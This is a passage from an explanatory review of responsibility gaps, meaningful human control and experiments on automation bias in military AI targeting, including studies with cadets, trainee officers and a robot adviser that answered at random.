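- **Public accountability gap:** officials cannot explain the decision to citizens, perhaps because a contractor keeps the software's workings secret.
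- **Active responsibility gap:** the people who build or use the system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. An engineer may regard the threshold for a red icon as a purely technical setting.

Learning software makes culpability gaps worse, but any large organisation can also cause them by spreading a harmful decision over so many people that each makes only a small and excusable contribution. These gaps can contribute to a moral crumple zone, because people who want someone to blame may settle on a scapegoat.

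Other philosophers doubt that the concept of a responsibility gap is sound. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2024) attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility, not to advanced technology.

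### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose closing the responsibility gaps through meaningful human control. They set two conditions for it, and both apply to the whole system of people, machines and procedures.

**Tracking** requires that this arrangement respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. The software does not have to represent the value of a child's life if an operator who sees a child can stop the attack. Tracking fails if the software keeps using an outdated base rate and nobody can correct it.

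**Tracing** requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can and cannot do. That person must also know that others may rightly hold them responsible for the system's behaviour, and must be able to fulfil that responsibility. Someone who signs off without having learned how the label is produced does not meet this requirement.

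Under these conditions, people other than the operator can also be responsible. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and prosecutors charged the backup driver. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the company also bears some responsibility because it chose to test unsafe features on public roads, as do the state authorities, who allowed the tests in order to attract technology firms.

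They do not think explaining the software's output is enough to close the gaps, or that it is always necessary. An explanation may come too late or reach only specialists. But a trained commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission can be culpable for the deaths it causes even if nobody can explain its last calculation.

### An approve button, ten seconds and one label

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes that oversight is effective if and only if the individual supervisor has causal power, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. The table applies these conditions to an operator who sees one fused label, "armed", and has ten seconds to press "approve". According to Cummings, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system also had ten seconds to veto the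 computer's choice in the Iraq war.

| Condition | Does the operator meet it? | What a better interface could add |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power: a real ability to change the outcome | Partly. Withholding approval may stop the attack, but the operator cannot ask for another look | Controls to reject, delay or request new data |
| Epistemic access: enough knowledge of the situation and of what each action will do | No. The label omits its sources, age and base rate, and the people nearby | Sources, times, conflicting reports and a wider view |
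| Self-control: the ability to choose an action and carry it out | Yes if alert, no if exhausted or unable to stay attentive | Little, since rest and workload matter more |
| Fitting intentions: wanting to prevent harm while giving other aims due weight | Unknown | Equal effort for approving and rejecting |

An operator's causal power depends on what happens after they refuse a request. If the software passes the request to another operator, or repeats it until someone approves, the refusal is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". An operator who is only on the loop, meaning that the system acts unless they intervene, has no causal power if they need eleven seconds to intervene and the system acts sooner.

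Lack of epistemic access is the clearest failure and the one a designer can do most to fix, but extra information takes time to read. If the improved screen lists five pieces of evidence and each takes two seconds to read, the operator has used all ten seconds before judging proportionality. Software could raise the alert earlier or let the operator pause the clock, but neither may be possible against an incoming missile. In that case, the decision a person can make with adequate knowledge is the earlier one, when a commander chooses where and when to switch the system on.

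Ten seconds may be plenty of time to stop something. Sterz and colleagues count it as a self-controlled decision when a supervisor hits the stop button milliseconds before a factory robot would injure a worker. The supervisor needs to know only that someone is about to get hurt, and an unnecessary stop usually does little harm. But an operator who approves an attack has to rule out several kinds of error first, any of which could kill a civilian.

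Operators' intentions depend partly on what the interface makes easy. A duty to explain decisions can make people more careful, but Sterz and colleagues warn that operators who must file a report after each override may stop overriding. A screen that asks operators for a reason whether or not they override would remove this incentive to avoid overrides. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) turns the four conditions into guidance for designers. It acknowledges that design may not stop people with bad or conflicting intentions, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

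In this theory, causal power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible. The operator with the bare label is therefore not responsible, or at least not fully, for an error that the label concealed. If the organisation still puts all the blame on that operator, it has created a moral crumple zone. The theory is less helpful in borderline cases because, by design, it doesn't define how much knowledge is "sufficient", and the amount surely differs between a lethal decision and the operation of a factory robot.

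### The capacity to respond

Longo objects to accounts that equate responsibility with control. He thinks they assume someone who can always intervene deliberately and with full awareness, which is unrealistic for a drone swarm operator. In his view, the moral work starts before any decision, because the interface affects what an operator can notice and care about. A thermal display makes a survivor's body heat stand out from the rubble, but it makes distress and ambiguity less noticeable. An operator could respond conscientiously to everything on the screen without ever seeing the most important fact.

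Longo draws on the philosopher Maureen Sie, who compares moral agents to participants in traffic. On her account, responsible people need to recognise relevant reasons, respond in a way that suits their role, and answer for their conduct in a practice of praise, blame and correction that develops over time. They do not need constant conscious control. Longo calls an operator's capacity to stay attentive and respond in this way "response-ability". To support it, he would have the interface show operators their current role, for example "acting as gatekeeper", and conflicting data. Logs would record the reasons available at the time as well as the outcome, so that reviewers could distinguish an overloaded operator from one who broke a rule, and both from one who reasonably disagreed with the rule.

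He also doubts that changing the screen alone can fix these problems. Organisations write procedures around the interface they have, and those procedures then appear on the screen as prompts. A legal requirement for human judgement can become a box that the operator ticks.

This approach suits a search mission, where one person supervises many drones and can correct most mistakes. It suits a strike less well, since a good review afterwards may improve later decisions but cannot undo the strike. Longo still keeps mission purpose, operating limits and morally significant classifications under human control, so he is closer to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci than his criticism of control suggests. He describes his design proposals as working hypotheses and leaves open how to test whether control is meaningful or merely procedural.

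### When oversight protects a flawed system

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, challenges the assumption that a person in the loop makes a system safer. He compared 41 policies, on uses such as criminal sentencing and child welfare, with research on how people use algorithms. Most of that research suggested that people could not provide the oversight the policies required. He concludes that requiring oversight can do harm, because it reassures the public about a faulty tool and shifts blame from the agency's leaders to its frontline staff.

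One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which let judges consult a computerised risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score can improve outcomes only by influencing the judge, so a score that is not allowed to change any outcome is useless. An approve button raises the same difficulty. If operators nearly always follow the label, the label in effect determines the targets, and the button mainly helps to justify the system.

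Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, then submit this case for public approval. If people must constantly override a tool to make it safe, he thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it. His evidence comes mostly from civil government and laboratory studies, and it includes an exception in which child welfare staff in one Pennsylvania county caught many of their algorithm's errors. Sterz and colleagues accept that the record is mixed but think we should define what would make oversight effective before dismissing it. A buyer could combine the two positions by requiring proof that operators using a particular interface catch errors.

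### When refusing help does harm

Insisting on human judgement can also lead to deaths. Suppose search software finds 90 of every 100 survivors and an unaided operator finds 70. An operator who ignores the software to make every decision personally leaves 20 more of every 100 survivors in the rubble. In war, the rule on precautions similarly means that a commander with a tool that demonstrably reduces mistaken attacks needs a good reason not to use it.

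Human discretion can introduce its own injustice. Green reports that American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Some philosophers conclude that society should accept responsibility gaps if the machines save enough lives. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defend a careful version of this view. People tolerate a bridge collapse for which no one is culpable if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would tolerate the same of intelligent machines, provided that the risk is as low as technology allows, both in total and for each person affected. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but reply that this standard leaves too much to engineers and that users of an opaque system may be unable to tell whether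 its errors fall unfairly on one group.

The argument that operators are wrong to refuse a program's help also depends on what the program is accurate at. A program that spots rifles better than any operator may still be no help in deciding who is a lawful target. If an operator has watched a man herd goats all morning and rejects the label "armed" as grounds for attacking him, the operator is using relevant evidence that the label omits. The charge of moral failure applies to an operator who has no such evidence and rejects advice that tests have shown to be more reliable than their own judgement on the same question.

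## Experiments on whether people follow machine advice about targets

Whether operators should follow a program's advice depends on how accurate the operators and the program are, but finding out whether they do follow it takes experiments. Modern experiments build on a study of simulated flying by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), *Does automation bias decision-making?* Students monitored instruments, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without. The students without the aid did better. Those with it missed events that it had not pointed out (errors of omission) and followed its recommendations even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted them (errors of commission).

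Both errors can occur with targets. An operator may overlook an armed man because the software drew no box around him (omission), or fire at a farmer because the software labelled him "armed" (commission). Recent experiments have mostly studied commission. Researchers give participants advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often participants follow it. Some also look for algorithm aversion by counting how often participants reject correct advice.

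A short calculation gives a standard for judging the results. Suppose an operator choosing between two answers is right with probability *p*, an adviser is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the adviser is right with probability *q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)], which is more than half exactly when *q* is larger than *p*. An operator who is right 72 percent of the time should therefore follow an adviser that is right 90 percent of the time, because the adviser will be right in 78 percent of their disagreements. The same operator should overrule an adviser that picks answers at random, which will be right in only 28 percent. The researchers know how accurate their adviser is, but the participants usually don't, so an experiment can show that following the advice was a mistake without showing that it was unreasonable.

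### A robot that answered at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a drone task that left people unsure of their own answers. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

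The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but its advice was unrelated to the pictures. The researchers had programmed it to disagree in half of the trials, whether or not the participant was right. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them photographs of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The instructions also said that surviving enemies would kill civilians, so never firing would lead to deaths too.

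In Experiment 1, 135 students worked with a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. They reversed 58.3 percent of their identifications when the robot disagreed and kept 98.8 percent when it agreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1 percent of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8 percent when the robot disagreed. They also reversed 61.9 percent of their decisions about whether to kill. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference.

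The fall of 18 points applies only to the trials with a disagreement, so participants lost about nine points over the whole session. They were somewhat selective about which answers they changed. If their first answers were as accurate in trials with a disagreement as in the others, the published figures imply that they gave up about 53 percent of their correct answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones. People who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their initial confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, and those who changed it at 49.

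Experiment 2 moved the task online, with 423 American adults whose average age was 42. They reversed 67.3 percent of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. The exact size of this fall is doubtful. Holbrook and colleagues report that participants were again less willing to abandon correct answers than wrong ones, so reversals at this rate should have left accuracy at about 45 percent or higher, unless first answers were unusually good in the trials where the robot disagreed. This discrepancy does not cast doubt on the high rate of reversals.

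The researchers also compared three versions of the adviser in Experiment 2. An animated humanoid that talked and gestured changed people's minds in 67.9 percent of disagreements, and a talking machine with cameras did so in 68.9 percent. A third version, which explained the task aloud at the start but then showed each verdict only in a text box, changed their minds in 65.1 percent. The text worked nearly as well as the other two, which is the study's most useful result for interface design because operational software is far more likely to show a text label than a friendly face.

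Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and by the standard above the participants were wrong to defer to the robot, but they had little means of knowing it. Participants in Experiment 2 rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 on a five-point scale and their own 2.9. Nobody told them after a trial who had been right. The robot agreed with them only half the time, which could have made them suspicious, but 12 trials are too few to tell whether it was reliable. A robot with 90 percent accuracy would agree with a typical Experiment 1 participant about eight times in 12, and in roughly one session in six it would agree six times or fewer.

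The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison. People who doubt their memory often defer to a confident colleague, so part of the effect may not be specific to machines. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their decisions more often, which suggests that they trusted its competence rather than just being polite. But they might have trusted a competent person just as much.

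Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. This is mildly reassuring, since bad advice to kill may be less persuasive than bad advice to hold back. Participants still changed their minds in both directions, though, and Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task did not resemble military target identification. They recommend repeating the experiment with trained people and more realistic material.

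### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) compared future army officers with civilians on one task. In 2025 they tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university, drawn from a 2022 survey in nine countries.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary by checking the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds each. They gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. The advice came from either "an AI algorithm" or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomly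 varied whether the advice was right. The picture showed enough for participants to check the advice in the five easier rounds, but hid one of the three features in the harder rounds.

The paper has two sets of figures for automation bias, and they differ by a factor of two:

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
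| Predicted rate in easy rounds where the AI advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The lower figures come from simple counts, 20 of 516 rounds for the cadets and 143 of 1,592 for the public. These include rounds in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error. The higher figures come from a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups such as age and sex, using only rounds with wrong advice. About half of all advice was wrong, so excluding the rounds with right advice roughly doubles the rate. The higher figures are the better measure of how often bad advice misled people. Their 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public.

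Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion rates of 44.4 percent among cadets and 45.1 percent among the public, and conclude that people rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. These rates probably do not measure aversion. They have the same denominators as the lower rates for automation bias, and those denominators match the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. If half of that advice was right, the 718 "aversions" among the public amount to about 90 percent of the rounds with correct advice, and the cadets' 229 to about 89 percent. Distrust is unlikely to explain so many cases. Many of these participants must already have given the right answer, so they had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. A better measure would include only participants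 who first answered wrongly and then received correct advice.

There is better evidence that cadets and civilians differ in automation bias, but the cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and teaching about AI made the cadets more careful. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians agreed. An earlier analysis of the whole nine-country survey had linked automation bias to knowledge of AI. But in the regression, neither participants' background in AI nor their beliefs about it predicted automation bias.

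Another possibility is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 percent, about what guessing would produce. Someone who can't apply the guide has no way to check the advice, even if the picture contains everything needed. A difference remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The groups also differed in nationality, sex and the year of the survey.

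The source of the advice made little difference. Cadets switched their answers in 6.5 percent of cases after advice from the algorithm and 6.1 percent after advice from the analyst. The civilian rates were 12.1 and 11.1 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. What the study calls automation bias could therefore be a general readiness to take advice.

The cadets did respond to the description of the adviser, switching 8.5 percent of the time when it was described as "extensively tested" and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, since testing is a good reason to believe advice. In this experiment, however, the adviser was wrong equally often under both descriptions. The description was therefore no guide to its accuracy, and an operator who reads "validated" on a start-up screen could be misled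 in the same way.

### A replica of an Israeli targeting system

Of the four studies, only *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, set out to reproduce a targeting system in military use. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a military decision support system and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. On the project's page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* (Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, 2025), they had left open whether officers would defer to AI because it seemed objective, or prefer human intelligence because they worried about the machine's limits and about who would answer for its errors.

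Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was larger when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

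In the other experiment, participants received more detailed information about the target, and the gap between the two sources disappeared. A reader describing the paper's figures in the comments under Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, says this version of the screen listed three pieces of source data. According to the abstract that Schneier reproduces, the explanations reduced aversion and led people to weigh the recommendations more thoughtfully.

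The lower approval rate for the software's targets in *Black Box Warfare* may not be algorithm aversion in the usual sense. If those targets were less sound than the analysts', the personnel were right to be wary. The disappearance of the gap does not by itself show better judgement either, because a screen that made officers equally willing to approve good and bad targets would also close it.

A preference for human sources also doesn't rule out relying too much on software. Suppose that 50 of every 100 proposed strikes deserve approval, and that officers approve 80 when analysts propose them and 70 when software does. The officers trust the software less than the analysts, but they still approve at least 20 bad strikes on its advice. To detect automation bias in the sense of following wrong advice, the researchers need cases in which the software is known to be wrong.

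According to the same reader, approval was also higher among men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary. These traits have nothing to do with the quality of the intelligence. If this is right, the choice of reviewer, as well as the design of the screen, could affect which strikes go ahead.

Reluctance to approve individual targets would not necessarily mean fewer strikes. To illustrate the difference in scale, Shereshevsky compares a traditional process that identifies a hundred lawful targets a year with a software system that generates fifty a day. The software would propose about 18,000 targets a year. Even if reviewers approved its proposals half as often as analysts' proposals, they would still approve about ninety times as many strikes. An experiment on individual decisions cannot measure this effect. Shereshevsky presents the argument as theoretical,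 since the law permits armies to attack lawful targets but does not require them to attack every one.

### On-screen labels for Australian trainees

The Australian Army study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to the situation of an operator who sees a label beside a figure on the screen. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes a worry similar to Cummings's, that soldiers who can blame a machine may take less care. Others expect labels to prevent mistakes. The study tested the assumption behind both views, that labels change what people do.

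In one experiment, 81 trainee officers each played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking. They were ordered to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In half of the clips a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, and in the other half a person walked past with a gun or a phone. A text label like those AI software produces was right in a third of the clips, wrong in a third and absent in a third.

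The first 54 trainees saw clear footage. When their results showed no effect of the labels, the researchers suspected that the weapons had been too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for the other 27. The labels again had no statistically significant effect. The shares of correct decisions were:

| Footage | Correct label | Wrong label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 54 trainees | 78.6% | 75.9% | 78.2% |
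| Blurred, 27 trainees | 69.4% | 72.2% | 66.7% |

The paper presents these as results for the rifle-and-camera clips alone, but their averages equal the totals for all clips, so they evidently cover both scenarios.

**Statistical power.** A result can fail to reach significance because there is no effect or because the sample is too small to show it. If each decision is treated as independent, there are 216 decisions for each kind of label with clear footage and 108 with blurred. The 95 percent confidence interval for the advantage of a correct label over a wrong one then runs from −5 to +11 percentage points for clear footage and from −15 to +9 for blurred. For the conventional 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, the true difference had to be about 11 points with clear footage and 17 with blurred. The researchers' own models, which treat the two scenarios separately, are less sensitive.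 For the same chance of detection in the rifle-and-camera clips, a correct label had to multiply the odds of a right decision by nearly three in clear footage and by more than four in blurred.

The study was therefore weakest for blurred footage, where labels should matter most, but it had enough data to detect an effect as large as the one Holbrook and colleagues found. In their Experiment 1, the published figures imply that participants' final answers were right in about 91 percent of trials when the robot was right and about 34 percent when it was wrong, a gap of 57 points. With both kinds of footage combined, the Australian data are hard to reconcile with a gap of more than about 8 points. Chance cannot explain so large a difference between the two studies. The Australian study could have missed a smaller effect. Wrong advice changed West Point cadets' answers in about 8 percent of the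 rounds where they received it, and the Australian study had roughly a one in three chance of missing a loss of that size.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that, with clear footage, trainees decided correctly 96.1 percent of the time when they should have held fire, but only 68.9 percent when they should have shot. They infer that the trainees hesitated to shoot. However, these percentages can't be the rates of correct decisions in the two situations. Armed and unarmed people appeared equally often, so the two rates should average to the overall rate of 77.6 percent, but they average 82.5 percent.

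The figures do fit if 96.1 percent is the share of decisions to hold fire that were right, and 68.9 percent is the share of decisions to shoot that were right. In that case, the trainees fired in about 68 percent of the clear clips, although only half showed an armed person. They shot about 94 percent of the armed people and about 38 percent of the unarmed ones. For blurred footage, the same correction gives about 90 percent and 51 percent. The study's statistical models are consistent with this reading, since they imply that trainees shot the person with the camera about 70 percent of the time in clear footage and 85 percent in blurred.

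The conclusion is the reverse of the published one, because the trainees fired too readily. They did so mainly because they mistook the unusually shaped camera for a weapon, and they remained confident when they were wrong. A correct label should prevent this kind of error, but the models test only the average effect of labels across all objects in a scenario, not whether labels stopped trainees from firing at people holding a camera.

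The trainees' comments suggest that they noticed the labels. With blurred footage, 37.7 percent said that correct labels had helped them and 45.2 percent said that wrong labels had hurt. Many added that they stopped trusting the labels after spotting a mistake, which was sensible because half of the labels shown were wrong. Several also found the clips slow, and the researchers think that people in a hurry might rely on labels more.

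### Why the results differ

The four studies differ in almost every condition that might affect reliance on a machine:

| | Holbrook and colleagues | Kahn and colleagues | *Black Box Warfare* | Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sample** | 135 students, then 423 online adults | 236 cadets and 702 young civilians | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | 81 trainee officers |
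| **Uncertainty** | High: a symbol seen for under a second | Low in easy rounds, high with a feature hidden | Varied with the detail given about the target | Low in clear clips, except for the camera; higher in blurred ones |
| **Chance to verify** | None: the symbol had gone | Good in easy rounds, for those who could use the guide | Better in the experiment with more information | Good: about 20 seconds to watch the person |
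| **Stakes in the scenario** | Killing civilians or sparing enemies | Mistaking a friendly aircraft for an enemy, or the reverse | Approving strikes with more or less civilian harm | Shooting an unarmed person or failing to protect colleagues |
| **Feedback on accuracy** | None | In practice rounds only | None reported | None, but clear footage exposed wrong labels |
| **Main result** | People reversed most contradicted answers | Wrong advice misled 8% of cadets and 18% of civilians | Less approval for software than for human sources | No significant effect of labels |

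The most plausible explanation for the largest difference is that the Australian trainees could check the advice by watching the person's hands and movements, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. Findings within both studies support this. Holbrook's less confident participants were more likely to defer to the machine, and the Australians said that labels influenced them more when the footage was blurred. A drone operator may be in either position. An operator following one man on a clear day can check the label "armed" against the video, but one who receives the same label from another aircraft's radar has nothing to compare it with.

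Whether people saw the machine's mistakes could also have contributed. The Australian trainees noticed the software's errors and gave its advice less weight afterwards, but Holbrook's participants never learned that the robot was guessing. In real operations, feedback is often slow or missing, since there may be no check on who died in a strike. An operator could therefore go on trusting a poor system for months.

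The civilians were the most easily led, so military background appears to fit the pattern. However, only Kahn and colleagues gave soldiers and civilians the same task, and their groups differed in skill at it. The Israeli and Australian studies included no civilians. Nobody has given Holbrook's memory task to soldiers, who might reverse their answers as often as civilians did when they cannot check them.

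High stakes do not reliably make people wary of machines. Holbrook and colleagues emphasised the deaths of children, and their participants still followed a robot's random advice. In *Black Box Warfare*, greater civilian harm widened the gap between how people responded to software and to human sources. Stakes may matter when people have a human alternative in mind or a reason to suspect the machine. Israeli personnel may also have taken the stakes more seriously than volunteers did, since some may have faced such decisions in war. Neither explanation has been tested, and both could be true.

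The results conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Holbrook and colleagues counted how often people followed an unreliable adviser. *Black Box Warfare* compared trust in software with trust in people. Someone could do badly on both measures by accepting too much advice in general and rejecting good software in favour of worse analysts. Only Kahn and colleagues compared the two sources and also knew whether each piece of advice was right. They found hardly any difference between following an algorithm and following a person.

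All of the experiments except *Black Box Warfare* used advice that was right only about half the time. This makes automation bias easy to count, because the advice causes every switch from a right answer to a wrong one. But such an adviser never earns trust, so people are right to reject its advice, and the experiments can reveal little about algorithm aversion. They may also understate automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. Skitka and colleagues likewise used an aid that was usually right. An army would not knowingly buy software that guesses, so the case to test is a system that is right 95 times in a row and then labels a child with a stick as a gunman.

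No study isolates the effect of any one of these conditions on the use of targeting software. To do that, researchers would need to have the same trained operators judge the same targets with and without the means to check them, while separately varying the potential civilian harm and the accuracy of the advice. They would also need to include advice from both people and software to distinguish reliance on machines from reliance on colleagues. *Black Box Warfare* varied the source of the advice, the collateral damage and the amount of information, but it measured approval, which does not show whether a particular approval was right.

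Errors of omission, half of the original finding of 1999, have hardly been tested. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not detect them, because participants could correct an answer only when advice arrived. The Australian clips without labels come closest to a test, and accuracy on them was about the same as on clips with labels. But each clip showed one unknown person in plain view. A real operator may search a whole village for hours with software that draws boxes around some people and misses others. None of these experiments shows how often that operator would check places where the software had drawn no box.

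## Experiments on moral choice and felt responsibility

Psychologists who study moral decisions record what people choose and how responsible they feel for it. An example is whether to bomb a mortar team when the blast may kill a family nearby and holding fire may lead to the deaths of allied soldiers. Such choices can't be marked right or wrong like answers in a target recognition test, where the aircraft in the picture is either friendly or hostile. The experiments closest to a drone operator's work come from Belgium's Royal Military Academy.

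### An aggressive adviser and a cautious one

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. Some scenarios posed a moral conflict and others had an obvious answer. The cadets worked without help in one block, with an "aggressive" AI in another and with a "conservative" AI in a third. In the moral conflicts, the AI's input influenced their choices.

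In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2023), an earlier trial of the method, 31 cadets saw a grid of 2,500 squares representing a radar display. Each of 100 light grey squares stood for ten allies, and a white square, if present, stood for an enemy. If a cadet held fire when an enemy was present, five allies died. Attacking killed the enemy but was likely to hit any allies fewer than five empty squares away. If a strike that hit allies killed one whole group of ten, attacking would save allied lives on average only when the chance of hitting allies was below one half.

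Since neither choice is simply wrong, an AI adviser that changes a cadet's mind has not caused the kind of error that researchers call automation bias. But whoever made the AI aggressive or conservative has made part of the judgement about how to weigh lives, as an engineer does when setting the threshold for a red icon.

Human advisers can influence moral choices in the same way as robots. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets spend three months on command exercises with an assistant, which was a robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. The cadets then faced a war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with six million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with four million. After written advice to minimise total deaths, about half the cadets in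 each group moved towards sacrificing civilians. The assistant then recommended protecting civilians, and most of those who had changed their answer changed it again, often back to their first choice.

Every cadet received the two recommendations in the same order, and no group answered three times without advice, so some of the change in answers may come from being asked again. Still, the second shift suggests that many cadets had not firmly decided for themselves. An operator who sees only one recommendation does not get the opposing argument that might have reversed their decision.

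Studies disagree about which moral advice persuades people. In Wolff's doctoral dissertation, advice to respect a moral rule made people more likely to follow it, but advice to sacrifice a few for many had little effect. Fabre, Mouratille and colleagues (2024), in *Making Moral Decisions With Artificial Agents As Advisors*, found that people with machine advisers became less willing to make such sacrifices, perhaps because they did not want to seem as cold-blooded as a machine.

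### A rating and a time estimate

In psychology, the sense of agency is the feeling of causing something through one's own action. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people, but they may give the answer that makes them look good, and cadets know that officers are supposed to stand by their decisions.

The indirect, or implicit, measure relies on intentional binding, an effect in which an action and its result seem closer together in time when the person acted deliberately. A participant presses a key, perceives the result after a short delay and estimates the delay. If the actual delay is 500 milliseconds, for example, and people estimate 400 milliseconds after their own deliberate act but 480 after an event they only watched, researchers take the shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

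In *Influence of AI behavior*, the cadets' implicit agency was higher in morally difficult scenarios than in easy ones, but they said they felt less responsible when working with either AI than when working alone. These results don't conflict, because they come from different comparisons. A cadet could be more absorbed in a hard decision and still feel that the AI shared it.

In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) report two online experiments. In the first, 142 people had to stop a circle from growing before they lost too many points, either alone or with a virtual partner, "Bobby", who could also stop it. They reported less control over the outcome when working with Bobby, but their time estimates, an implicit measure of agency, indicated more. The second experiment showed that this pattern depended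 on Bobby's apparent ability to act, not just his presence.

Le and colleagues suggest that ratings reflect a conscious judgement about who is responsible, while time estimates reflect how strongly the mind links an act to its effect. Knowing that Bobby could have stepped in lowers the ratings but does not weaken that link.

The time measure is disputed. Some experiments found similar compression when one event caused another without anyone intending it, so the estimates may reflect causation more than a sense of agency. A machine partner also does not always raise implicit agency. In a 2012 flight simulation, Bruno Berberian and colleagues found that it fell as automation increased. Le and colleagues counted only the trials in which the participant acted, so the difference may depend on how much work the machine takes over. Anyone who tested an interface with time estimates alone could conclude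 that its operators feel they carried out a strike, when the same operators would say that the software had decided.

### Fifteen seconds or four

Cummings's Patriot crews had ten seconds to veto an engagement. *Split-Second Decisions* (2025) tested whether having less time makes people rely more on a machine. In Belgian-style drone scenarios, cadets and officers decided whether to bomb a position, with or without help from an AI that was sometimes obviously wrong.

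According to the supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*, the researchers wrote 128 scenarios that varied in the importance of the target and the risks to civilians, infrastructure and allies. Five expert officers picked out 15 clear cases for attacking, 15 clear cases against and 55 moral dilemmas. Five other officers then said what they would do in the dilemmas, and the researchers kept 15 in which at least one officer would have attacked.

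*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with the same design and 36 participants, who may be the same people. Participants had 15 seconds per decision in half of the blocks and 4 seconds in the others. After each decision they saw a picture of the outcome, good or bad, and rated their responsibility from −100 to 100. They attacked in 96 percent of the cases that clearly favoured attacking, 2 percent of the cases that were clearly against it, and 60 percent of the dilemmas.

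The expert officers had chosen to attack only 20 percent of the time. If that figure refers to the 15 dilemmas that the researchers kept, exactly one officer in five would have attacked in each, because none of the 15 had a lower share. The "dilemmas" would then be cases in which most experienced officers agreed to hold fire but the participants usually attacked. If the figure covers all 55 dilemmas, the officers may have been much more evenly divided over the final 15. Either way, the participants' 60 percent attack rate doesn't show how often Belgian officers would attack in a war, because the participants knew that nobody would die.

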